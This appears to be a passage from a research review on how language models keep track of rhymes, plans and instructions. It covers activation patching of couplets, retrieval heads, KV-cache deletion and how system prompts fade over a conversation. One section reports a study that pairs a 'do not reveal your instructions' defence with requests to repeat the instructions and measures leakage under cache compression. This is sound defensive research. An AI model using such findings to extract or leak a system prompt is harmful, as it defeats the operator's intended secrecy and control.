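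*CASE* (2026) proves that when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the answer can depend on the instruction even if no answer token can attend to the instruction in any layer or head. The influence can pass through the states of the reasoning tokens and through the earlier words of the answer. A blocking test is meant to detect the relay through the states, but the words can confound it. If the instruction is to answer in French, for example, French already in the text is a cue to continue in French. The test therefore needs an instruction or plan that stays out of the text until the model acts on it.

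## Rhyming couplets: a stored plan against a fresh look at the cue

A rhyming couplet comes close to the test that the blocking experiments lacked. The last word of the first line is the cue that sets the rhyme. The model doesn't need the rhyme until the end of the second line, typically about eight tokens later, and the words in between don't have to reveal it. The model could work out the rhyme at the line break and store it there as a digest of the cue to read later. Or it could re-read the cue by attending back to it near the end of the second line. A line break has no sound, so any information about the rhyme at that position must have come from earlier tokens.

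### Planned words in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a poem that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" by writing "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had trained a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's activations into features, each meant to respond to a single concept. Features for possible rhyme words such as "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

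When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The "like a" comparison was also missing, so the features had influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. In another test, they injected features for a chosen word into 25 poems, and 70% of the lines ended with that word. The same kind of injection at other tokens had no effect. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and outsiders can't repeat the work because the model's weights are not public.

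*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) separates the two effects, both of which Claude 3.5 Haiku showed. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the text before the word so that the word will fit.

### One couplet, two patches

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same kind of plan in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In one of their prompts, the first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the second begins "and hoped that", which a model might finish with "dawn would end the night". Another prompt replaces "fright" with "fear". Ma and Rui used activation patching to copy a state from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, then counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear", as in "someone would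 appear".

Patching the states at the line break tests whether the model stores a planned rhyme there. The word "fright" is still in the context with its states unchanged, so the rhyme should switch only if later tokens read it from the line break.

Patching the rhyme word is harder to interpret. In the lower layers, it should switch the rhyme whether the model stores a plan at the line break or looks back at the rhyme word later, because information from that word has not yet reached the line break. In the higher layers, it should no longer switch the rhyme if the model relies on a copy at the line break. A stored plan therefore predicts that patching the rhyme word switches the rhyme up to a certain layer, after which patching the line break does.

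In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, this crossover happened at around layer 30. The effect of patching the rhyme word dropped sharply there, while the effect of patching the line break rose to a peak of 63% at layer 33 (53% of the depth). The estimate is rough because it comes from five pairs of prompts with 20 completions each, and the rate at that layer ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Steering vectors, which add the average difference between two groups of rhymes, showed the same pattern with more data. At the line break, they switched the rhyme in 85% to 95% of completions between layers 30 and 40.

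No other model showed a crossover. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the rhyme word worked throughout the network, and patching the line break did almost nothing at any layer. These models seem to read the rhyme word itself, and to keep reading it in layers above most of the cut-offs from the blocking experiments.

Ma and Rui also patched all layers of one position at once. The table shows how often the line then took the other prompt's rhyme.

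| Model | Rhyme word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
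| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

The two figures for Gemma-3-27B add up to more than 100% because patching the rhyme word also changes what the line break copies from it. Patching single tokens in the second line never switched the rhyme in any model. This is evidence against the rhyme information passing through any one of those tokens, though it could still pass through several together.

### Decodable at the line break, but mostly unused

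Probes alone would have suggested that planning at the line break is much more common. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the word that would end the second line, and tested them on 200 others. As a control, they trained probes on ordinary text to predict tokens at various distances ahead. At eight tokens ahead, the control probes did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. The couplet probes at the line break did far better, although the rhyme was also eight tokens away on average.

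Probes on the line break also did better than probes on the tokens of the second line, which are closer to the rhyme. The performance gap between probes on the line break and probes on the first token after it grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In the other two families, the gap was indistinguishable from zero in the smaller models and clearly positive in the largest.

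In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the line break contains information about the rhyme, but this information has almost no effect on the rhyme the models write. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may attend to the rhyme word and accumulate its content without any later token using it.

### Five heads that move the rhyme

Ma and Rui looked for the attention heads in Gemma-3-27B that carry the rhyme to the line break. Replacing the output of one head at a time, in layers 27 to 45, had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the rhyme word. Replacing the outputs of the top one, two or three heads together had almost no effect, but replacing the top five made 46% of the lines take the new rhyme. That is 73% of the effect of replacing the whole state at the best layer, which changed the rhyme in 63% of lines. When fewer heads were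 replaced, the remaining heads may have supplied enough of the original rhyme to cancel the change.

Two of the five heads are in layer 30 and three are in layer 28. Three of the five give at least 95% of their attention to the rhyme word.

A stricter test isolated the path from the rhyme word through these heads to the line break:

1. Run the "fright" prompt with only the rhyme word's state replaced by the one from "fear", and save what each head outputs at the line break.
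2. Run the unmodified "fright" prompt and insert those saved outputs for the chosen heads.

The five heads now switched the rhyme in 57% of completions, or 90% of the full effect. Random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did replacing MLP outputs. Adding more of the top-ranked heads didn't help, and with 15 the rate fell to 32%. The 90% is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, and other couplets might involve other heads. Ma and Rui also leave open whether the model reads this state in normal use or only responds when an experimenter replaces it.

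### What later tokens read

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found a second model that uses the line break. They steered 23 models of up to 32 billion parameters from one rhyme to another. Steering at the rhyme word worked in all of them, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and the older Gemma-2-9B. Size can't be the whole explanation, because a 9-billion-parameter model uses the line break and a 70-billion-parameter one doesn't.

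In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues also found two heads, in layers 30 and 31, that read the rhyme while the model writes the second line. Setting these heads' outputs to their values under steering reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. At every token of the second line, both heads attend only to the rhyme word and the line break, but they affect the prediction mainly towards the end of the line. Even a model with a plan at the line break therefore still attends to the end of the first line for each new word.

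Hanna and Ameisen traced how Qwen3 models look back at the first line of a couplet to find a rhyme. When Qwen3-14B completes a couplet whose first line ends in "stayed", it shows little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Partway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line of verse become active. These features direct attention to the end of the first line. Features for the sound "-ayed" then appear in the second line and stay active until the model writes "laid".

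The two studies seem to disagree about backward planning. Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each finished couplet and the last word of the second, then let the model fill in that word. In every model, the new word fitted the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line had been leading up to that rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen3 models towards a new rhyme, and the larger models produced it about 40% of the time. But the words these models wrote before the new rhyme made it no easier to produce than the words of the original line did.

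Both results are possible if a model settles on the rhyme a few words before the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found some features that act at that point, such as one that promotes "night" before the model has written "in the". A short set phrase like "in the night" would help a model fill in the missing word, even if the first half of the line had nothing to do with the rhyme.

### Small models choose the rhyme as they write it

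Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, repeated Anthropic's experiment on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using publicly available transcoders. Jacopin uses "prolepsis" to mean an early commitment that no later layer corrects. One prompt is a four-line poem whose third line ends in "about" and whose fourth stops just before its last word. Jacopin suppressed the features for words like "out" and injected the one for "around" at each position in turn. The probability of "around" rose to 0.46 when the feature was injected at the final position, and stayed near 0.00000005 for every other position.

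The study's first version, from April, presented this as a replication of the planning site in Claude. The July revision corrected that claim, because the spike is at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme, and the line break has no causal effect in either model. The study does replicate the finding that the intervention works at a single position. But the effect of an intervention just before the model writes a word is no evidence that the model chose the word in advance.

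*Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026) extends the negative result to 8,640 generated lines. None of the features the experimenters found changed the rhyme when injected at the line break, at any strength, although the same features changed it when injected where the model writes the rhyme. Patching without features showed no effect at the line break either, so the transcoders probably didn't cause the negative result. Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than these models by the study's estimate, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

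Jacopin also reports that six methods that work directly on the residual stream, including steering vectors and patching, failed to change the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B. This failure can't be general to small models, because Maar and colleagues steered rhymes in models with as few as 1 billion parameters, and Ma and Rui switched the rhyme in Llama-3 1B more than half the time by patching the rhyme word.

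### Computed for later, or a by-product?

A later token can use information from an earlier state whether or not the model computed it for that purpose. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call it pre-caching if the model computes the information for later tokens even though it doesn't help with the current one, and breadcrumbs if the model computes it for the current token and it also happens to help later ones.

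Ordinary training adjusts the computation at each token to reduce errors at that token and at all later ones that read its states. Wu and colleagues removed the influence of later errors, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier states, but it never learns to prepare them for later use. If it does as well as an ordinary model, breadcrumbs are enough, meaning that the states computed for the current prediction also suffice for later ones.

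They first built a task that rewards preparation. At each position n the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ that is 0 or 1, and has to output

yₙ = zₙ × [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) × xₙ

The sine of the current number is never part of the current answer, but any of the next ten answers may depend on it. With the switch on 30% of the time, an ordinary two-layer transformer had an error of 0.003, while the myopic version had an error of 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Probes confirmed that the ordinary model computed each sine in its first layer, making it available to later positions.

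On natural text, preparation mattered much less. A small GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training and 5.33 when it couldn't read earlier states, so the myopic model kept 94% of the benefit of earlier text. The gap between ordinary and myopic training widened with size in the Pythia models, which went up to 2.8 billion parameters, but all the training texts were only 64 tokens long.

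This distinction is separate from the one between a stored plan and a fresh look. Qwen3-14B retrieves the rhyme sound late, but it has already computed that sound at the end of the first line. The sound of "stayed" helps little in predicting the comma after it, so the model may well compute the sound for the later rhyme. Conversely, the unused rhyme information at the line break in Llama-3.1-70B may be a by-product of attention to the previous word. Wu and colleagues did not test rhymes, but a myopic model that rhymed as well as an ordinary one would show that by-products are enough for rhyming.

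Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how far ahead a model's states are informative. They compressed all the states of a prompt below the top layer into a single code, and did the same for the top-layer state at each later token. They then calculated the mutual information between the two codes:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

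This measure is zero if the codes are independent and grows as one becomes better at predicting the other. In small models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, it fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. In models trained to find a path through a network of nodes, it stayed high for the later steps. On the shorter paths, the prompt's code predicted the second intermediate node better than the first, as if the model worked backwards from the goal.

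The planning horizon therefore depends on the task. But the code combines every position in the prompt, so a plan at the last token and a useful state at an early one would look the same. Like a probe, mutual information can't show that later tokens use the information.

### A comma that keeps the place in a list

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, found a punctuation mark whose state does guide what comes next. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, a row of panels, each with a shape and a letter. When asked for the letter inside each heart, the model listed the letters from left to right, separated by commas. The correct next letter depends on which ones it has already listed.

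The experimenters copied the model's state at a comma into a run on another image, where the model had not yet given any answers. In the original run, the model had just listed letters from panels 2 and 4. The new image had hearts in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. If the copied state stored a count of two, the model should skip two hearts and answer from panel 3. If it stored the set of finished panels, the model should answer from panel 1. With the state from layer 20 of 36, the model answered from panel 6 in 98.4% of cases, so the state recorded that the model was done up to panel 4.

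The model works out its place in the list again at each comma. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked the comma's attention to the letter just before it, the model repeated that letter in 67.8% of lists. They point out that a model passing a running state from answer to answer would soon run out of layers. The written list is the lasting record, and at each comma the model uses it to form a short-lived plan for the next item.

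### From rhymes to a user's instructions

The couplet experiments change the rhyme word but keep the request for a couplet, so they show where a model finds the sound it needs but don't test where it holds the instruction to rhyme. The model also has to rhyme only once, a few tokens after the cue, whereas an instruction about tone or language applies to every sentence of a long answer.

The components involved don't seem to be general either. When Maar and colleagues steered models towards a different answer at a question's question mark, the article before the answer changed from "an" to "a" to match. But in Gemma-2-9B, the two heads that carry rhymes contributed little to this change, and a head in layer 39 mattered more. Hanna and Ameisen likewise conclude that models learn to plan for one task at a time. So the five heads in Gemma-3-27B probably aren't where that model handles instructions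 in general, and the line break may have no special role outside verse.

The patching method carries over from couplets to instructions better than the location does. An experimenter can change one word of an instruction, such as the word an answer must end with, and patch the activations at either that word or the punctuation after it. The results from Qwen3 and Llama-3 are a good reason to run this test before calling a decodable state a plan.

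Gandikota and colleagues came closest to testing an ordinary instruction when they added "List them from right to left" to the question. They found 16 heads in layers 18 to 23 that read this sentence. When they blocked those heads from attending to it, the model went back to listing from left to right in 98.4% of cases. When they blocked every other head, it still followed the instruction equally often. So this model needed a small set of heads to read the instruction's own tokens, and no copy elsewhere made up for the loss. But the lists were only a few letters long, so the result doesn't show what happens hundreds of tokens after an instruction.

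## Attention heads and the cache: how the model reads back and what deletion does

Qwen3-VL-8B needed only 16 of its attention heads to read "List them from right to left". Work on long documents has similarly found that a small minority of heads fetch words from far back in the text. If models re-read instructions in the same way, deleting the cached states that those heads read should make a model lose the instruction, unless it has a copy elsewhere.

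### Retrieval heads

Suppose a long document contains the sentence "The password for Lisbon is walnut" and ends by asking for Lisbon's password. A head whose query at the last token matches the key at "walnut" can copy that word into the answer.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, called the heads that do this retrieval heads. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asks about it. A head copies a token if its highest attention weight falls on a token in the needle and the model writes that same token next. The head's score is

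retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all needle tokens

A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and counted heads averaging above 0.1 as retrieval heads. In models from four families, 3% to 6% of heads qualified, while 45% to 73% scored zero. Variants of the same base model, such as a chat version, had nearly the same retrieval heads.

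Switching off about 50 heads, starting with the highest-scoring, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50 out of 100. Switching off random heads did much less damage. As more of the strongest heads were switched off, the models went from recovering only part of the needle to making up answers. When a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads were attending mostly to the first token. This token acts as an attention sink, where a head can put its weight when no other token is relevant, because the sink's value has little effect.

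In Mistral 7B, removing these heads hardly affected answers the model gave directly from memory. It did much more harm when the model reasoned in writing before answering, because each step has to refer back to the question.

#### Depth

Retrieval heads usually lie in the middle or upper layers. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) found strong ones almost exclusively in the second half of two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) identified 13 heads in Mistral 7B that copy from earlier occurrences of the current word, all in layers 15 to 22 of 32 (47% to 69% of the model's depth). The first LLaMA 7B, an older model, is an exception, since *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that heads in its layers 8 and 10 mattered for looking up entries in a list.

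The depth of the heads can also change with the length of the text. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) found that the heads one model used only at 8,000 tokens were at layer 33 on average, while those it used only at 128,000 tokens were at layer 52.

A model may read its instructions at other depths. A retrieval head has to copy a word into the output, but a model that obeys "Answer in French" doesn't write "French", so a head that reads this instruction could score zero. Heads that copy content may also be in later layers, because the model must first work out what to look for. This would fit the finding that a translating model still needs the source sentence in layers where it no longer needs the examples.

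*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) drops the copying requirement. Its score adds up a head's attention from every token i of the question to every token j of the relevant passage:

QRScore(h) = Σᵢ Σⱼ attention of head h from i to j

Users of this method typically keep the top 1–2% of heads, according to *DySCO* (2026). An experimenter could replace the passage with an instruction and find the heads that attend to the instruction, but this would not show what those heads copy. For ranking documents, *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) found that heads from layers 17–24 or 28–35 worked clearly better than heads from layers 10–17.

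#### Different heads for different tokens

The fixed list of retrieval heads is an average over steps. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, recorded which heads were copying at each step. Llama 3.1 8B used about 13 at a time, but 238 of its 1,024 heads copied at some point. The sets at neighbouring tokens had an average overlap of 0.28, where 1 would mean identical sets.

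In a second experiment, the researchers ran each step once to find the active heads, switched those heads off and ran the step again. Accuracy fell from 100% to zero as they increased the number of heads switched off to 20. Other heads from the fixed list became active but couldn't make up for the loss. A large drop was likely, though, because the researchers had picked the heads that were copying the answer at that step.

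Lin and colleagues also report that the final hidden state at one token predicts which heads will retrieve two tokens later, with a correlation of 0.92. They interpret this as planning, but a simpler explanation is that a model halfway through copying a sentence will probably still be copying it two tokens later.

Retrieval heads seem to form during ordinary pretraining. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) counted an average of 4 in one type of model at the end of pretraining (4.2% of the heads examined) and 7 after further training, including the original 4.

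### Exact words reach further than descriptions

Oskin measured how far back in a text a model can find information. Oskin hid a seven-digit code, labelled with a word, in a long text with three decoys in the same format. The question either used the label or described it without sharing any content word, as "the pet" might describe "the cat". The models could attend to the whole text. The table shows how often they gave the right code.

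| Question | Distance back | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 1,000 tokens | 95% | 89% | 99% |
| Description | 5,000 tokens | 63% | 44% | 84% |
| Description | 20,000 tokens | – | 17% | 75% |
| Description | 32,000 (Mistral) or 128,000 (Llama) | 7% | 9% | 0% |
| Exact word | 32,000 (Mistral) or 128,000 (Llama) | 89% | 94% | 94% |

The larger model could use descriptions over much longer distances, but it too failed at 128,000 tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, the surrounding text at the longest distance also differed from the text at shorter distances, so distance may not explain all of its decline.

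The way these models encode position might be part of the explanation, but it can't be the main reason the descriptions fail. The models split each key into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. In Mistral 7B, the fastest of the 64 pairs completes a turn every six tokens and the slowest every five million. A pair helps a query find a key only while the rotation between them is small. At a distance of 200 tokens, 39 pairs still meet this condition, and at 32,000 only 15 do. But the slow pairs are enough to find an exact word. When Oskin changed the stored positions of distant keys within the range the model was trained on, the model still found the code in every test. Even with the passage moved closer, the descriptions worked in only 1 of 25 cases.

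When the models wrote down what the description referred to before answering, Mistral's score rose from 9 to 56 out of 81, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 13 to 61. The word was then in the recent text, and the models could use it to find the passage.

Most standing instructions resemble the descriptions in this test. "Answer in French" shares no content words with a question about tax law 32,000 tokens later. The results therefore make it less likely that a model finds such an instruction by matching its meaning to the current question. It may instead rely on the instruction's position in the text, on later states, or on its own earlier answers. The results don't predict that models will ignore a system prompt (the block of instructions at the start of a conversation) at that distance, because a system prompt is easier to find. It has a fixed position and usually no decoys.

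#### Two visits to the same passage

Oskin also controlled when a distant passage was visible. Mistral 7B gave the right code in 75 of 81 cases when the passage became visible just before the label word in the question, and in none when it became visible just after that word. Mistral also failed in all 16 tests where the passage was in the cache while the model processed the question but was removed before the model wrote the digits.

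So the model has to find the passage when it processes the label word in the question, then go back to the passage for the digits when it generates the answer tokens. The question's states seem to contain something like a pointer to the passage, but not the code itself.

This seems to conflict with DeLise and Cromelin's finding that a secret code survived the removal of its original states, but their models only had to pick the code from four candidates. That takes 2 bits of information, while writing seven digits takes about 23. A relay that passes on a rough trace of the code could succeed at the first task and fail at the second. Many instructions are closer to the first task because they specify one of a few options, such as French or English.

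### Gemma 3: distant text at every sixth layer

Llama 3 attends to the whole text at every layer, according to *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026). In Gemma 3, only the global layers do this, for texts of up to 128,000 tokens in all but the smallest version, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The model has five local layers for every global one, starting with a local layer. In the 27-billion-parameter version, a local layer attends to only the latest 1,024 tokens.

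Counting from 0, the global layers in that version are every sixth layer from 5 to 59. Li and colleagues searched these layers for task vectors. The model can directly read an instruction more than 1,024 tokens back at only these 10 of its 62 layers. For this reason, *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* looked for long-range retrieval heads in Gemma 3 only in the global layers.

The heads that carried the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B are in layers 28 and 30. If Ma and Rui also number layers from 0, both are local layers. Their heads can read a rhyme word a few tokens back but couldn't read an instruction from the start of a long conversation. So even within one model, which layers read an instruction can depend on how far back it is.

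Local layers can still relay information over longer distances, moving it up to 1,023 positions per layer. Five consecutive local layers can carry it 5 × 1,023 = 5,115 positions, and all 52 could carry it about 53,000, less than half of the maximum text length. A global layer can also start a relay by bringing the instruction to a recent token, which nearby tokens then read in the local layers above.

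It is uncertain how well models use such chains. Wu and colleagues point out that the first Mistral 7B, which relied on a sliding window, failed the needle test, and that the next version, which used full attention, passed it. Other changes between the two versions may have contributed, and the needle test again requires exact copying.

### Deleting cached states

Cached states take up a lot of memory in long conversations, so engineers have developed rules for deleting some of them. Applying these rules also tests how well a model follows instructions when part of the cache is gone. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested five of these rules on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B.

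One experiment started with 541 prompts from IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as a required language or format. As compression deleted more of the cache, some instructions failed much sooner than others. When a prompt contained several instructions, the models almost always followed a language instruction under light compression, but compliance fell quickly as compression increased.

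They then built system prompts from two parts. One was a defence, which told the model not to reveal its instructions and to answer any request for them with "I can't assist with that request." The other was a directive taken from IFEval. They compressed only the system prompt, before the user's message arrived. That message either asked for something the directive covered or asked the model to repeat its instructions, and they measured how much of the directive the model leaked.

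When the defence came first, both models kept following the directive well even under heavy compression, but they soon began to leak it. Leakage fell again at the highest compression because they had lost the text they would have leaked. When the directive came first, compliance with it dropped quickly as compression increased.

The cause was mostly how each rule chooses what to keep. The last two columns of the table show how much two fixes helped, with Llama's figure first and Qwen's second.

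| Rule | States it keeps | Part it favours | Gain from protecting key words | Gain from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | The first few and the most recent | The later one | 0.20, 0.17 | 0.22, 0.18 |
| SnapKV | Those the last few tokens attend to most | The later one | 0.05, 0.12 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| H2O | Those that later tokens attend to most on average | The later one | 0.02, 0.11 | 0.01, 0.02 |
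| TOVA | Those the very last token attends to most | The defence, in either order | 0.03, 0.07 | 0.02, 0.02 |
| K-Norm | Those with the smallest keys | The earlier one | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.02, 0.01 |

The first fix protects the states of one phrase in the defence, from "do not disclose" to the end of the prescribed refusal. The second deletes the same proportion of each part. Both keep total compression the same. The gain, measured over compression from 40% to 70%, is the average of the rise in compliance with the directive and the fall in leakage, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

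The fixes helped StreamingLLM most, since it had been deleting nearly all of the earlier part. K-Norm already split its deletions almost equally between the parts but still performed badly, because it kept the wrong tokens within each part. Splitting deletions equally is therefore not enough if a rule doesn't also keep the states that matter.

#### What deletion says about relay

When the defence came first, the model computed the directive's states while the defence was still visible, so those states could have copied it. If they did, the copy was too weak to keep the model from leaking once the defence's own states were deleted. This counts against the idea that each instruction's states carry forward the instruction before it. It also counts against the idea that the end of the system prompt holds a summary of the whole prompt, because StreamingLLM would have kept that summary.

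There may still be a digest at the end of the defence itself. The equal-shares version of StreamingLLM keeps the most recent states of each part, so it would keep both such a digest and the defence's closing words. Either could explain its large gain.

The experiment doesn't test relay into a conversation, because the user's message arrived only after the deletions, so no token of the question or the answer could attend to the full defence. To test that, an experimenter would have to let the model answer a few messages normally, delete the defence's states, keep all later ones, and then ask for the instructions.

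Oskin's results also suggest that relay is weak between separate passages. In one test, the question led to a passage that only referred to a second passage, which contained the answer. The model had computed the first passage's states with the second in context, but it could not get the answer from those states at long range.

### Attention to the system prompt over a conversation

A model can also stop following an instruction even when nothing has been deleted. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." At each round, they replaced one user message with a test question and used a program to check the reply. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its system prompt within eight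 rounds and began to follow the other chatbot's.

They suspected that attention was the reason. For a system prompt of s tokens, its share of one head's attention at token t is

π(t) = Σ (attention weight on token i), for i = 1 to s

In the head they plotted, from Llama 2 7B, this share stayed almost level while the model wrote an answer and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Evenly spread attention would have made the share decline steadily as the text grew. The evidence linking this to lost compliance is thin, since it comes from one head in a smaller model than the one whose behaviour they measured.

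More recent work partly supports the finding that compliance declines. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2026 study that found this decline in several model architectures. But in *Drift No More?* (2025), drift levelled off after a number of turns, and reminders could shift the level where it settled.

#### How fast a prompt's effect fades

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the effect inside the model. The experiment gave a model two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, and compared the residual streams at matching positions. Any difference had to come from the prompts. In trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the difference after t tokens shrank roughly as

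difference ∝ t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers

At α = 0.6, the difference after 1,024 tokens is about 8% of what it was after 16. The difference between two unrelated sentences faded at about the same rate as the difference between two sentences that varied by one word. Xiang proposes that the cause is dilution, since a prompt of P tokens makes up a share P/(P + t) of the text after t more tokens, and that share shrinks as the text grows.

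Xiang also proves an upper limit for a transformer with L layers:

difference ≤ C × P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

The 1/t factor comes from dilution, and the logarithmic factors come from relay, which can add one for each layer after the first. C doesn't depend on t or P, but in trained models it is so large that the limit is too loose to be useful at the lengths tested.

The same study divided the difference into a direct part, from attention to the prompt, and a relayed part, from attention to later tokens. At about 1,000 tokens, in the layers above the first, the relayed part made up 73% to 97% of the squared difference in an untrained model with 160 million parameters, and 41% to 56% after training. The figures for the trained model are rough because the two parts partly cancel each other, but they still suggest that later tokens carry a good deal of the prompt's remaining effect. However,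 the prompts were ordinary sentences unrelated to the text that followed, so preserving them would have been of little use in predicting that text.

#### Strengthening attention

Li, Liu and colleagues' remedy, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights so that the total stays at 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.04 becomes 0.2. On Llama 2 70B, this kept the model closer to its instructions but somewhat lowered its accuracy on a general-knowledge test. For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax did as well as or better than repeating the system prompt, although repetition worked better late in the conversation.

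Xiang instead added a term to the attention scores of the prompt's tokens:

s × ln((q + 1)/P)

Here q is the current position and s sets the strength. With s = 0.5, a 10-token prompt and 1,000 tokens of text, each prompt token's weight grows tenfold before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Qwen2.5-0.5B, told to answer only in French, wrote entirely in French in 31% of 2,048-token samples without the boost and in 94% with it. The 1.5-billion-parameter version went from 84% to between 94% and 100%. The boosted models also tended to repeat the instruction. A constant boost of the same average size worked just as well on the larger model and caused less repetition.

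Compliance also tended to rise in multi-turn conversations, but again no more than with a constant boost. The benefit therefore comes from extra attention in general rather than from cancelling the dilution exactly.

These results show that the instruction's own states remain usable after thousands of tokens, and that increasing attention to them improves compliance. They are weaker evidence that fading attention caused the failures, since the increase might also help a model that had ignored the instruction for some other reason. When the instruction is to write in French, the French already written also adds to the effect.

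Xiang warns against using attention weights alone to measure a prompt's influence, because much of the weight on a prompt may go to attention sinks, which carry almost no information specific to that prompt. The same problem could affect the attention share that Li, Liu and colleagues plotted, since a system prompt comes at the start of the text, where sinks usually form.

### Whether the cache carries more than the words

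A cached state could hold little more than its token's identity, or also conclusions the model drew from the context. Oskin split the values of distant tokens in Mistral 7B into a part specific to the token and a remainder from its context. The token part alone kept 84% of the values' benefit for predicting text, and the remainder alone kept 18%.

Oskin also recomputed the states of a passage from its own words, with no text before it, and put them into the cache. The model still found and copied the code in all 16 tests at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Evidently, the model can copy a code using only the information that the passage's own words supply. Recomputing failed in DeLise and Cromelin's test because the remaining text no longer contained the code, so the original states held information that the remaining words did not.

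In a 2025 Anthropic experiment on introspection, researchers inserted an out-of-place word into Claude's answer and then asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude usually said it was a mistake. When the researchers added a representation of the same word to Claude's internal states before that point, Claude was more likely to accept the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the change in Claude's answers must have come from the altered states.

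Claude may be checking its earlier states for an intention to write the word, or the added representation may have made the word seem to fit the conversation, so that Claude accepted it without consulting any record of a plan. The alteration also put something into the states that the text would not have produced. In normal use, the model computes every cached state from the text before it, so the cache can hold conclusions and plans drawn from that text but no independent information. The experiment therefore shows that a model can use earlier states to judge its own output, but not how often it stores an intention there unprompted.

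## Conversations with the plan or secret left out of the text

Because a model computes its cached states from text, experimenters can also study persistence by changing the text. Some have replayed an agent's task without the plan the agent wrote at the start. Others have asked chatbots to keep a secret that never appears in the conversation. Several of these studies concluded that models don't hold on to plans or intentions, but the results are weak evidence about whether a model can retain what it has read after the text is removed. In most of the studies, the model either never had the information or lost much else along with it.

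### Replaying a household task without its plan

An agent is a model that works on a task in steps, choosing each action after reading the result of the last. ALFWorld is a collection of text-based household tasks. An agent might have to find a tomato, heat it and put it somewhere. When it reaches a countertop, it reads a line listing what is there.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, studied agents that write a plan before they act. Their method, replay pairing, compares two versions of one conversation:

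1. Run the agent on a task and save the conversation, including the exchange in which it wrote its plan.
2. Make a copy without that exchange, keeping every later action and observation the same.
3. Feed both versions to the model. Just before each action, save the residual stream at the last token and compare the two versions at the same layer.

The measure is

contrast = 1 − cos(a, b) = 1 − (a · b)/(|a| |b|)

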